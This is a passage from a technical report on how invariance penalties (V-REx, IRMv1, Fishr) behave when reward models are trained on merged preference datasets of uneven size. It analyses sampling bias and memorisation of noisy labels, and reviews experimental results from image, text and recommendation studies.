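(1/b)[μ₄ − ((b − 3)/(b − 1))v²],

where v is the true gradient variance, b the number of pairs and μ₄ the fourth central moment, the average fourth power of the gradient's deviation from its mean. Fishr squares differences between these estimates, so its bias has the same form as that of V-REx, with this expression in place of σ_e²/b_e and a sum over all entries.

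The fourth power makes rare features hard to measure. A feature unrelated to the preference gives gradients of ±0.5 under the null reward when a pair differs in it by 1. If every pair differs this way, a batch of 32 pairs estimates the gradient variance with a standard error of about 4% of that variance. If only 2% of pairs do, the standard error is 124% of the variance.

The next table gives the expected penalties when both sources have a flip rate of 15%, every margin is 1.73 and the quality feature differs by 1. All the true penalties are zero.

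| Pairs from each source | V-REx | IRMv1 | Fishr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 and 32 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 62 and 2 | 0.050 | 0.099 | 0.012 |
| 63 and 1 | 0.097 | 0.195 | Undefined |
| 100,000 and 2,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.000008 |

The last row shows that most of the bias comes from small batches, not from the size of the dataset. But small differences between whole datasets can matter at large λ. For example, Kamath and colleagues obtained a null predictor when a stable feature's agreement with the labels varied by half a percentage point. The standard error of a 75% agreement rate is 1.0 percentage point for 2,000 pairs and 0.14 for 100,000.

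### An experiment with 256 and 8,192 samples

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of sample size in their experiment with one stable feature and one shortcut. They ran it with 256 and then 8,192 samples from each of the four environments. Every update used all the training data, so small batches did not affect the results. Across several penalties, the stable feature was damaged earlier with 256 samples than with 8,192.

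The cause was measured for a simpler penalty, which matches the average value of each feature across environments. The stable feature had the same true average everywhere, so any measured difference was sampling error. The average penalty coefficient on that feature was 0.0286 with 256 samples and 0.0005 with 8,192. At λ = 100, this added a penalty of 2.86 for using the stable feature in the smaller datasets and 0.05 in the larger ones, compared with 0.2 from ordinary weight decay.

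The experiment varied the total amount of data but kept all four environments the same size. Its results support the idea that sampling error damages useful features, but do not show how much damage a single small environment would do.

### Repeating the small source

For a fixed batch size and equal loss variances, V-REx has the least bias when each batch is split equally between the sources. But with 32 pairs from each source per batch, training goes through the small source in about 63 steps and the large one in 3,125. The model therefore trains on every small-source pair 50 times for each pass through the large source, which gives it many chances to memorise wrong labels.

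A warm-up without a penalty makes this worse. With Fishr's default warm-up of 1,500 steps, the model would go through the small source 24 times before the penalty starts, but would see less than half of the large source.

Suppose again that 15% of labels in both sources are wrong and the margins are 1.73, so both risks are 0.423. During the warm-up, the model memorises all 300 wrong labels in the small source. Their loss drops close to zero and the source's training risk falls to 0.138, although the model has learned nothing new about quality.

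V-REx then raises the loss on the small source, whose weight at λ = 10 is −1.85 by the gradient formula in the section on V-REx. This has little effect on the memorised pairs, whose gradients are almost zero, and mostly lowers the margins of the 1,700 correctly labelled pairs. If the penalty applies from the start of training, the weight reaches zero after the model has memorised about 105 wrong labels, so V-REx can limit memorisation as well as cause harm.

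V-REx does not limit memorisation in the same way if the small source is noisier. With flip rates of 5% in the large source and 25% in the small one, the small source has the higher risk, so V-REx gives it extra weight. At λ = 10, with the other margins still at 1.73, that weight would fall to zero only after the model had memorised 471 of the 500 wrong labels.

IRMv1, by contrast, pushes the margins up once the model has memorised all the small source's wrong labels. In the example with equal noise, this memorisation changes the small source's derivative from 0 to −0.22, which means that larger rewards would fit its training labels better. If the two sources share their margins, the large source counteracts this push, because larger rewards would be overconfident there. If the model can recognise the small source, that source's margins can keep growing and the penalty falls towards zero.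 Before memorisation is complete, IRMv1 can discourage further memorisation. At λ = 10, the coefficient on the remaining wrong labels becomes negative once the model has memorised about 54 of them.

Under Fishr, a memorised pair contributes almost no gradient, so memorising all 300 wrong labels lowers the small source's gradient variance for the quality feature from 0.128 to 0.003, while the large source's stays at 0.128. The resulting penalty is 0.0039. Training can reduce it by shrinking the quality feature, as in the earlier examples. Undoing the memorisation would also reduce it, but small changes in the margins of memorised pairs barely change their errors.

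Sampling each batch in proportion to source size avoids the extra repetition, but a batch would then need 1,632 pairs to include 32 from the small source.

### Removing the sampling bias

One remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. For V-REx, the corrected penalty is

V̂ − ((K − 1)/K²) Σ_e σ̂_e²/b_e,

where σ̂_e² is the variance of the losses from source e in the batch, calculated with b_e − 1 in the denominator. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) traces this correction to a 1954 paper by Cochran and describes the convention of replacing negative results with zero.

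Replacing negative variance estimates with zero makes sense for reporting a variance but not for training. If two sources have equal true risks and their batch averages are roughly normal, this truncation leaves about 48% of the original bias. Without it, the penalty is sometimes negative but correct on average.

Developers may first want to test whether sources differ. Lum and colleagues warn that bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, adds sampling error of its own and needs a second correction. In their example with census income data, the usual measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected estimate did not.

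Another remedy uses two independent batches from the same source. Arjovsky and colleagues multiply their average derivatives instead of squaring one of them:

P̂_e = Ĝ_e⁽¹⁾ Ĝ_e⁽²⁾.

The errors in the two batches are independent, so the expected product is exactly G_e². A developer can get the two batches by splitting one in half. Averaging the product over all pairs of different examples in a batch gives Ĝ_e² − τ̂_e²/b_e, which is the same as subtracting the estimated bias.

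The same approach works for V-REx if the two halves supply separate estimates of each source's deviation from the mean risk:

(1/K) Σ_e (R̂_e⁽¹⁾ − R̄⁽¹⁾)(R̂_e⁽²⁾ − R̄⁽²⁾).

For Fishr, the gradient variances replace the risks, and each half needs at least two pairs from every source.

Removing the bias still leaves the estimate noisy. In the 15% flip example, the small source's IRMv1 product averages zero, but its standard deviation is 0.38 when each half contains only one pair from that source and 0.024 when each half contains 16.

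Moving averages reduce the noise by combining batches. For V-REx, a developer could track each source's risk with

R̃_e ← ρR̃_e + (1 − ρ)R̂_e.

An exponential moving average of each dataset's loss, with decay ρ, multiplies the sampling variance by (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) if the model changes slowly and the batches are independent. For ρ = 0.95, this factor is 0.026. With a 63/1 split and a loss standard deviation of 0.5, the bias in the V-REx penalty falls from 0.063 to 0.0016. However, the average lags behind the model because its measurements have a mean age of 19 steps. For Fishr, separate moving averages of the gradient and the squared gradient would allow a variance estimate even when each batch has only one pair from a dataset.

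### Allowing for memorisation

These estimators remove the error from sampling a batch, but they don't correct for memorisation. If the model has memorised the small source, the estimated risk on that source is too low in every batch.

Held-out pairs avoid this problem. A developer can set aside part of each source and use its risk to calculate the V-REx weights,

w_e = 1 + 2λ(R_e^held − R̄^held),

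while taking the gradients from the remaining pairs. For IRMv1, the gradient of G_e² is 2G_e∇G_e, so the first factor can come from the held-out pairs and the second from the training pairs. Fishr can similarly use held-out variances to measure the differences between sources.

Holding out 500 of the small source's 2,000 pairs to estimate its risk would remove a quarter of its training data. If the losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate would have a standard error of 0.022. At λ = 10, an error of that size changes the source's V-REx weight by about 0.22.

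Using held-out risks in V-REx can also make memorisation worse. When the model memorises wrong labels in the small source, its held-out risk on that source tends to rise, so V-REx gives the source more weight, which encourages further memorisation. Training therefore still needs early stopping or another limit on memorisation. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) found that early stopping helped GroupDRO on a language task where stronger weight decay did not.

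They also proposed a size adjustment that needs no held-out data. With strong weight decay, one of their image models had a gap between training and test accuracy of 15.4 percentage points in the smallest group, but only 1.0 in the largest. To allow for such gaps, they add an estimate to each group's training risk and minimise

max_e (R_e + C/√n_e),

where n_e is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by tuning.

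V-REx could use the variance of the same adjusted risks. For sources of 2,000 and 100,000 pairs, the adjustments differ by 0.019C, so offsetting a memorisation gap of 0.1 takes a C of about 5.2. The adjustment stays fixed during training, while memorisation usually grows with each pass over the data, so the same C can be too large early on and too small later. Like subtracting a noise floor, the adjustment has no effect on IRMv1 or Fishr.

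## What have experiments found?

No published experiment appears to compare V-REx, IRMv1 and Fishr on reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Recent work on biased reward models uses other methods. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change a reward model's loss on parts of a benchmark, then retrains the model on reweighted pairs. Ng and colleagues isolate bias-free latent variables before training the reward model. *RVPO* (2026) penalises variance between reward objectives, rather than between datasets, while training a language model. In its tests on medical questions, performance rose and fell as the penalty coefficient grew, with one run per setting. Another experiment used V-REx as a baseline in language-model post-training, where it lowered accuracy on safety and moral reasoning, but did not train a reward model.

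Most of the evidence on V-REx, Fishr and IRMv1 comes from image and text classification. Several studies of preference learning also enforce some kind of invariance, but of different quantities from the ones these penalties constrain.

### Colored MNIST

Ramé and colleagues tested all three penalties on Colored MNIST. The two training environments have the same proportions as sources A and B in the quality-and-length example, with digit shape in place of quality and colour in place of length. A network that used only colour would score 10% in the test environment, where colour agrees with only 10% of labels, and one that used only shape would score 75%. All methods used the network and schedule tuned for IRMv1, in which λ stays low for 190 passes through the data and then jumps. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over ten runs.

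| Method | Training | Test | Test with grey digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 86.4 ± 0.2 | 14.0 ± 0.7 | 71.0 ± 0.7 |
| IRMv1 | 71.0 ± 0.5 | 65.6 ± 1.8 | 66.1 ± 0.2 |
| V-REx | 71.7 ± 1.5 | 67.2 ± 1.5 | 68.6 ± 2.2 |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6 ± 0.9 | 71.2 ± 1.1 | 70.2 ± 0.7 |
| Fishr, last layer only | 71.0 ± 0.9 | 69.5 ± 1.0 | 70.2 ± 1.1 |
| Fishr, earlier layers only | 65.6 ± 1.3 | 73.8 ± 1.0 | 70.0 ± 0.9 |

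Every penalty raised test accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. The penalties differed from each other by much less, and the 1.6-point difference between V-REx and IRMv1 is about as large as the spread between runs.

The pooled network classified 71% of grey digits correctly (last column), so it had learned to recognise shapes but gave colour more weight. A pooled reward model in the quality-and-length example fails in the same way, since it rewards quality but rewards length more.

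Fishr also equalised the risks across the training environments, although its formula does not include them. The squared gap in risk was 0.010 after pooled training and 0.000004 after Fishr. This effect comes partly from the gradient with respect to the classifier's output bias, which is always zero in a Bradley–Terry reward model. The version of Fishr restricted to earlier layers omits that gradient and still had the highest test accuracy, so Fishr can suppress a shortcut without it. But applying that version to a reward model would require per-example gradients for the language model itself, which take far more memory than those for the reward head.

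### DomainBed

DomainBed is a benchmark of seven image datasets, each divided into domains. Researchers train on all domains but one and test on the one left out. Each method gets 20 random hyperparameter settings, and the whole search runs three times.

Two of the datasets are synthetic. One is a version of Colored MNIST with a different network, and the other is Rotated MNIST, where pooled training and all three penalties score about 98%. The other five use real images. VLCS combines four photograph collections, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife pictures from cameras at four locations. PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet mix styles such as photographs, clip art and sketches. Training on these five starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

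The next table gives the accuracies that Ramé and colleagues report when they choose hyperparameters using a validation set from the test domain. The margins are standard errors.

| Dataset | Pooled training | IRMv1 | V-REx | Fishr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 57.8 ± 0.2 | 67.7 ± 1.2 | 67.0 ± 1.3 | 68.8 ± 1.4 |
| VLCS | 77.6 ± 0.3 | 76.9 ± 0.6 | 78.1 ± 0.2 | 78.2 ± 0.2 |
| PACS | 86.7 ± 0.3 | 84.5 ± 1.1 | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 86.9 ± 0.2 |
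| OfficeHome | 66.4 ± 0.5 | 63.0 ± 2.7 | 65.7 ± 0.3 | 68.2 ± 0.2 |
| TerraIncognita | 53.0 ± 0.3 | 50.5 ± 0.7 | 51.4 ± 0.5 | 53.6 ± 0.4 |
| DomainNet | 41.3 ± 0.1 | 28.0 ± 5.1 | 30.1 ± 3.7 | 41.8 ± 0.2 |
| Mean of all seven | 68.7 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 70.8 |

Fishr beats pooled training on all five real datasets, but its lead is more than twice the combined standard error only on OfficeHome and DomainNet. Three quarters of its 2.1-point lead in the overall mean comes from Colored MNIST. IRMv1 is worse than pooled training on every real dataset. V-REx is slightly better than pooled training on two of them and worse on the other three, including by 11 points on DomainNet.

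The results depend heavily on how the hyperparameters are chosen. In a second comparison, the validation set came from the training domains instead.

| Method | Colored MNIST, test-domain validation | Real datasets, test-domain validation | Colored MNIST, training-domain validation | Real datasets, training-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 57.8 | 65.0 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| IRMv1 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 52.0 | 61.6 |
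| V-REx | 67.0 | 62.5 | 51.8 | 61.9 |
| Fishr | 68.8 | 65.7 | 52.0 | 64.0 |

With training-domain validation, the penalties' advantage over pooled training on Colored MNIST almost disappears. Pooled training, V-REx and Fishr all score about 10% in the hardest case, where colour agrees with 10% of test labels. Colour predicts the validation labels better than shape does, so validation selects a network that relies on colour.

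Choosing λ for a reward model by accuracy on held-out pairs would have the same effect. In the quality-and-length example, the pooled reward matches 85% of held-out labels from sources A and B, and the quality-only reward matches 75%. In the new source, length matches 30% of labels (colour matches 10% in the Colored MNIST test), so the pooled reward's accuracy falls to 30%, while the quality-only reward's stays at 75%. Ramé and colleagues defend test-domain validation on the grounds that users would label some examples before deploying a model. For a reward model, those labels would have to come from people or tests that do not share the length bias.

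### Small batches and moving averages

DomainBed also provides evidence on sampling noise. The first Colored MNIST experiment used batches of 25,000 images, whereas DomainBed draws batch sizes between 8 and 512. In the hardest Colored MNIST case, with test-domain validation, Fishr scored 34.0% without a moving average of the gradient variances and 58.9% with one. V-REx rose from 55.2% to 59.9% when a moving average of the risks replaced the batch risks, although the standard errors were 4.0 and 2.6 points. On OfficeHome, Fishr scored 0.7 points higher with the moving average, and V-REx scored 0.2 points lower.

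Ramé and colleagues suggest that averaging helps when batches are too small to reveal slight differences between domains. For Fishr, the benefit could also come from a stronger penalty. Its rescaling makes the penalty's gradient roughly 10 to 100 times as strong at the moving-average settings they used, so the comparison changes the penalty's strength as well as its noise.

The warm-up period mattered less. With no moving average, it raised Fishr's mean accuracy on Colored MNIST from 58.6% to 59.8% and left its accuracy on OfficeHome unchanged at 67.5%. Restricting the penalty to the last layer instead of the whole network had a larger effect on IGA, which matches average gradients, raising its OfficeHome score from 56.9% to 67.2%. That result supports applying gradient penalties to the reward head alone.

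The penalties make their large gains when domains differ in how strongly a feature predicts the label, as in Colored MNIST. In the real datasets, domains differ mostly in what the images look like. Merged preference datasets can differ in both ways, for instance in how much labellers favour length and in which topics the prompts cover. DomainBed provides little evidence about sources of uneven size, because Fishr's training procedure draws equal batches from every domain and pooled training gives each domain equal weight.

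### IRMv1 on text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) compared IRMv1 with pooled training on text. They kept the language model DistilBERT frozen and trained only a linear layer on its 768 features. For two classes, this is close to training a reward head on a frozen language model, except that a reward head's input is the difference between two responses' features.

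Their first experiments created shortcuts in three ways:

- **Label-generated features:** the label determines which token appears in the text, with some errors. RLCD's labels similarly influence how its responses are written.
- **Confounding:** a hidden variable affects both the label and the token. In preference data, the labeller's expertise could affect both the questions asked and the answers preferred.
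- **Selection bias:** the dataset keeps more examples in which some feature agrees with the label. Filtering preference pairs could have this effect.

Each shortcut was stronger in one training environment than in the other and reversed in the test data. The table lists test accuracy in per cent for pooled training, then for IRMv1.

| Shortcut | Helpfulness of book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
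|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection bias | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRMv1 did better in all nine tests. On data like the training data, it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points because the shortcut was still useful there. Each test varied one kind of shortcut across two environments. This is the favourable case in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, where there are more environments than features that vary. A merged preference dataset may not fit this case, since it may have several such features and only a few sources.

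IRMv1 had an advantage even when the shortcut's strength differed little between environments, and the advantage tended to grow with the difference. The experiments had enough data to detect small differences. With 40,000 examples per environment, as for the book reviews, a shortcut's agreement with the labels has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, compared with roughly one point for a source of 2,000 preference pairs.

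Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring shortcut, the association between gender and profession in short biographies. They resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype for 99% of people in one environment and 80% in the other, flipped a quarter of the labels, and reversed the association in the test data. Over ten pairs of professions, mean accuracy rose from 43.4% with pooled training to 78.8% with IRMv1. The gain was larger for similar professions (43.9 points) than for dissimilar ones (26.9), mainly because models trained on pooled data relied more on gender when the professions were hard to tell apart. For attorneys and paralegals, however, IRMv1 raised accuracy from 8.4% to only 47.1%. A reward model might similarly rely more on length when two responses are close in quality.

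A final experiment added the names of two actors to film reviews. One name usually appeared in positive reviews and the other in negative ones. The table gives accuracy on the original reviews, on reviews with a name that matched the sentiment, and on reviews with a name that contradicted it.

| Method | Original review | Matching name | Contradicting name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 75.9 | 87.0 | 57.4 |
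| IRMv1, λ = 100 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 67.1 |

The penalty made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on reviews without an added name. At λ = 10, overall test accuracy was 74.5%, slightly above the 73.9% from pooled training, but the classifier still relied heavily on the names. The language model may already associate these actors with certain kinds of films, so the names, like length, can carry some meaning.

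Researchers built all these environments to differ in a known shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues note that Dranker and colleagues found in 2021 that IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, but did better when they built the environments around a known bias. Preference datasets are more like the genres, because nobody designed them to differ only in length bias.

### Equal label noise

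Noisy labels can make a model trained on pooled data rely more on a shortcut. Qiao and Low prove this for a linear classifier with enough features to memorise every training label. Gradient descent favours the solution with the smallest weights, and each memorised example makes the weights larger.

Suppose an invariant feature agrees with every true label and a shortcut agrees with a share γ of them. Someone then flips a share η of the n labels at random. A classifier that uses the invariant feature has to memorise ηn examples. One that uses the shortcut has to memorise n[(1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη], which is more by

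n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η).

If the invariant feature needs larger weights than the shortcut, the classifier relies on the shortcut when memorising the extra examples that the shortcut misclassifies increases the weights by less than this difference. Label noise makes that more likely by reducing the number of extra examples. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99, flipping 25% of the labels reduces that number from 10 to 5.

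The classifier has no bias term, so the argument also covers a reward head whose features are differences between responses. But a preference for length is usually much weaker than this shortcut. If the longer response is truly better in 60% of 1,000 pairs, a reward based on length has to memorise 400 more pairs than one based on quality, or 200 more if 25% of the labels are flipped.

On Colored MNIST, pooled training did about as well as IRMv1 and V-REx when there was almost no noise, and fell behind as noise increased. Qiao and Low then trained networks for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, with 25% of labels flipped. Pooled training and GroupDRO memorised the wrong labels, while IRMv1 and V-REx with strong penalties largely did not.

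The advantage did not extend to photographs. In Waterbirds, the background often reveals the type of bird, and in CelebA, hair colour is associated with gender. The researchers first divided each dataset so that every combination of label and shortcut was a separate environment. They also tried mixing the combinations in two environments, one of which had twice as many examples that contradicted the shortcut as the other. The table gives accuracy on the combination with the lowest accuracy, without added noise and with 10% of labels flipped.

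| Dataset and environments | Pooled, no added noise | IRMv1, no added noise | V-REx, no added noise | Pooled, 10% | IRMv1, 10% | V-REx, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, separate | 86.7 | 87.0 | 87.4 | 61.4 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
| Waterbirds, mixed | 81.5 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 64.6 | 63.3 | 66.6 |
| CelebA, separate | 88.1 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 63.1 | 59.3 | 60.2 |
| CelebA, mixed | 71.7 | 75.4 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 62.4 | 69.9 |

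With 10% noise, IRMv1 did worse than pooled training in all four cases. V-REx did better in the two mixed cases, which are closer to preference data because nobody has to label the combinations. But its leads of 2.0 and 4.5 points are less than twice the combined reported errors.

The methods also did no better than pooled training when the test images came from new domains. On PACS with 25% of labels flipped, pooled training scored 74.5%, IRMv1 71.0% and V-REx 73.5%. On OfficeHome with 10% flipped, the scores were 62.2%, 61.2% and 60.6%, respectively.

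Qiao and Low offer several explanations. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, so they have less chance to memorise labels. The shortcuts in real images may be harder to learn than a digit's colour. The mixed environments also differed by less than two percentage points in how well the shortcut predicted the label, which may be too little for an invariance penalty to work.

Developers usually start a reward model from a pretrained language model and train it for only a few epochs, so protection against memorisation may matter little for large preference datasets. It could matter more for a small one that is repeated many times to keep batches equal. These experiments support the claim that IRMv1 and V-REx can limit memorisation, but they don't test whether either can handle one source with more wrong labels than another, because every training environment had the same flip rate.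 The main comparisons also leave out Fishr.

### Invariant embeddings in reward models

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) comes closest to this report's setting because it trains Bradley–Terry reward models with an invariance penalty. Its method, DIAL, uses labelled pairs from a source domain and unlabelled responses from a target domain. A second output head, the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between the source and target embeddings, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other. Training updates the language model to reduce this distance while the reward head learns the source preferences.

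The experiments used Gemma-2b, a small language model. The table compares DIAL with a reward model trained only on source preferences and one trained on target preferences, which DIAL does not use. The last row shows rank correlation with human essay scores. The other rows show accuracy averaged over the datasets tested.

| Transfer | Source preferences only | DIAL | Target preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
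| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal to informal writing | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short arguments to long essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL did as well as training on target preferences in the tests across languages, but much worse on essays. Two simpler methods that added a text-prediction loss reached rank correlations of 0.562 and 0.558 on essays.

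Wu and Choudhury prove that the error in the target domain is at most the source error plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance. The proof assumes that both domains have the same true reward function. If the target labellers valued something different, matching the embeddings would not reveal the difference.

The penalty also uses no preference labels, so it cannot detect that labellers favour length more in one source than in another. In the quality-and-length example, if sources A and B contained exactly the same responses, their embeddings would already match, but V-REx would still detect the difference in risk. CORAL, which matches feature covariances across domains, has the same limitation. It scored 58.6% on DomainBed's Colored MNIST, barely above the 57.8% of pooled training.

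DIAL can also penalise harmless differences, because information about the prompt cancels from the margins but still affects the embeddings. Two sources with different topics would therefore have different embeddings even if their labellers applied the same standards. This matters less in the cross-language experiment, which used translations of the same kinds of questions.

### Invariant policies

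Other studies apply invariance after or without reward modelling. In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) train a language model to earn similar average rewards on different groups of data. The method doesn't need group labels because a classifier assigns responses to groups to maximise the differences in reward between them. The language model then learns to perform well on the harder groups, where it is also allowed to move further from its starting point. The paper reports better results than standard reinforcement learning on assistant and summarisation tasks.

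Equalising average rewards resembles V-REx, but it uses rewards from a reward model that is already trained. If that model overvalues length, a language model could satisfy the constraint by writing long answers for every group. Inferring the groups would also be risky when a reward model's training labels are noisy, because a division that maximises differences in loss could put most of the wrong labels in one group. V-REx would then give that group extra weight.

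Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) add an invariance penalty to DPO for language models that recommend products, films or books in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*. Their method, CausalDPO, clusters training examples by their internal representations and treats the clusters as environments. The penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy to measure how much the distribution of the model's outputs for preferred items differs between clusters.

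The tests of CausalDPO changed the popularity of items, the time period or which items users had seen. On Yelp, CausalDPO placed the right item among its top ten recommendations in 1.53% of cases, compared with 1.02% for the best competing method. This hit rate rose from 0.55% to 0.61% on MovieLens and from 0.59% to 0.64% on Book-Crossing. The average improvement over four measures was 17%, but the absolute gains were small because the task was to rank the whole catalogue.

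CausalDPO compares outputs, whereas V-REx, IRMv1 and Fishr compare losses or their gradients, which depend on the labels. In the earlier example, every pair has a true margin of 1 in source C and 3 in source D. A version of CausalDPO for reward models that matched margins across sources would penalise the true reward in that example, but IRMv1 would not. Zhao and colleagues also use clustering to infer environments, which partly follow item popularity and time, whereas a developer who merges preference datasets already knows where each pair came from.
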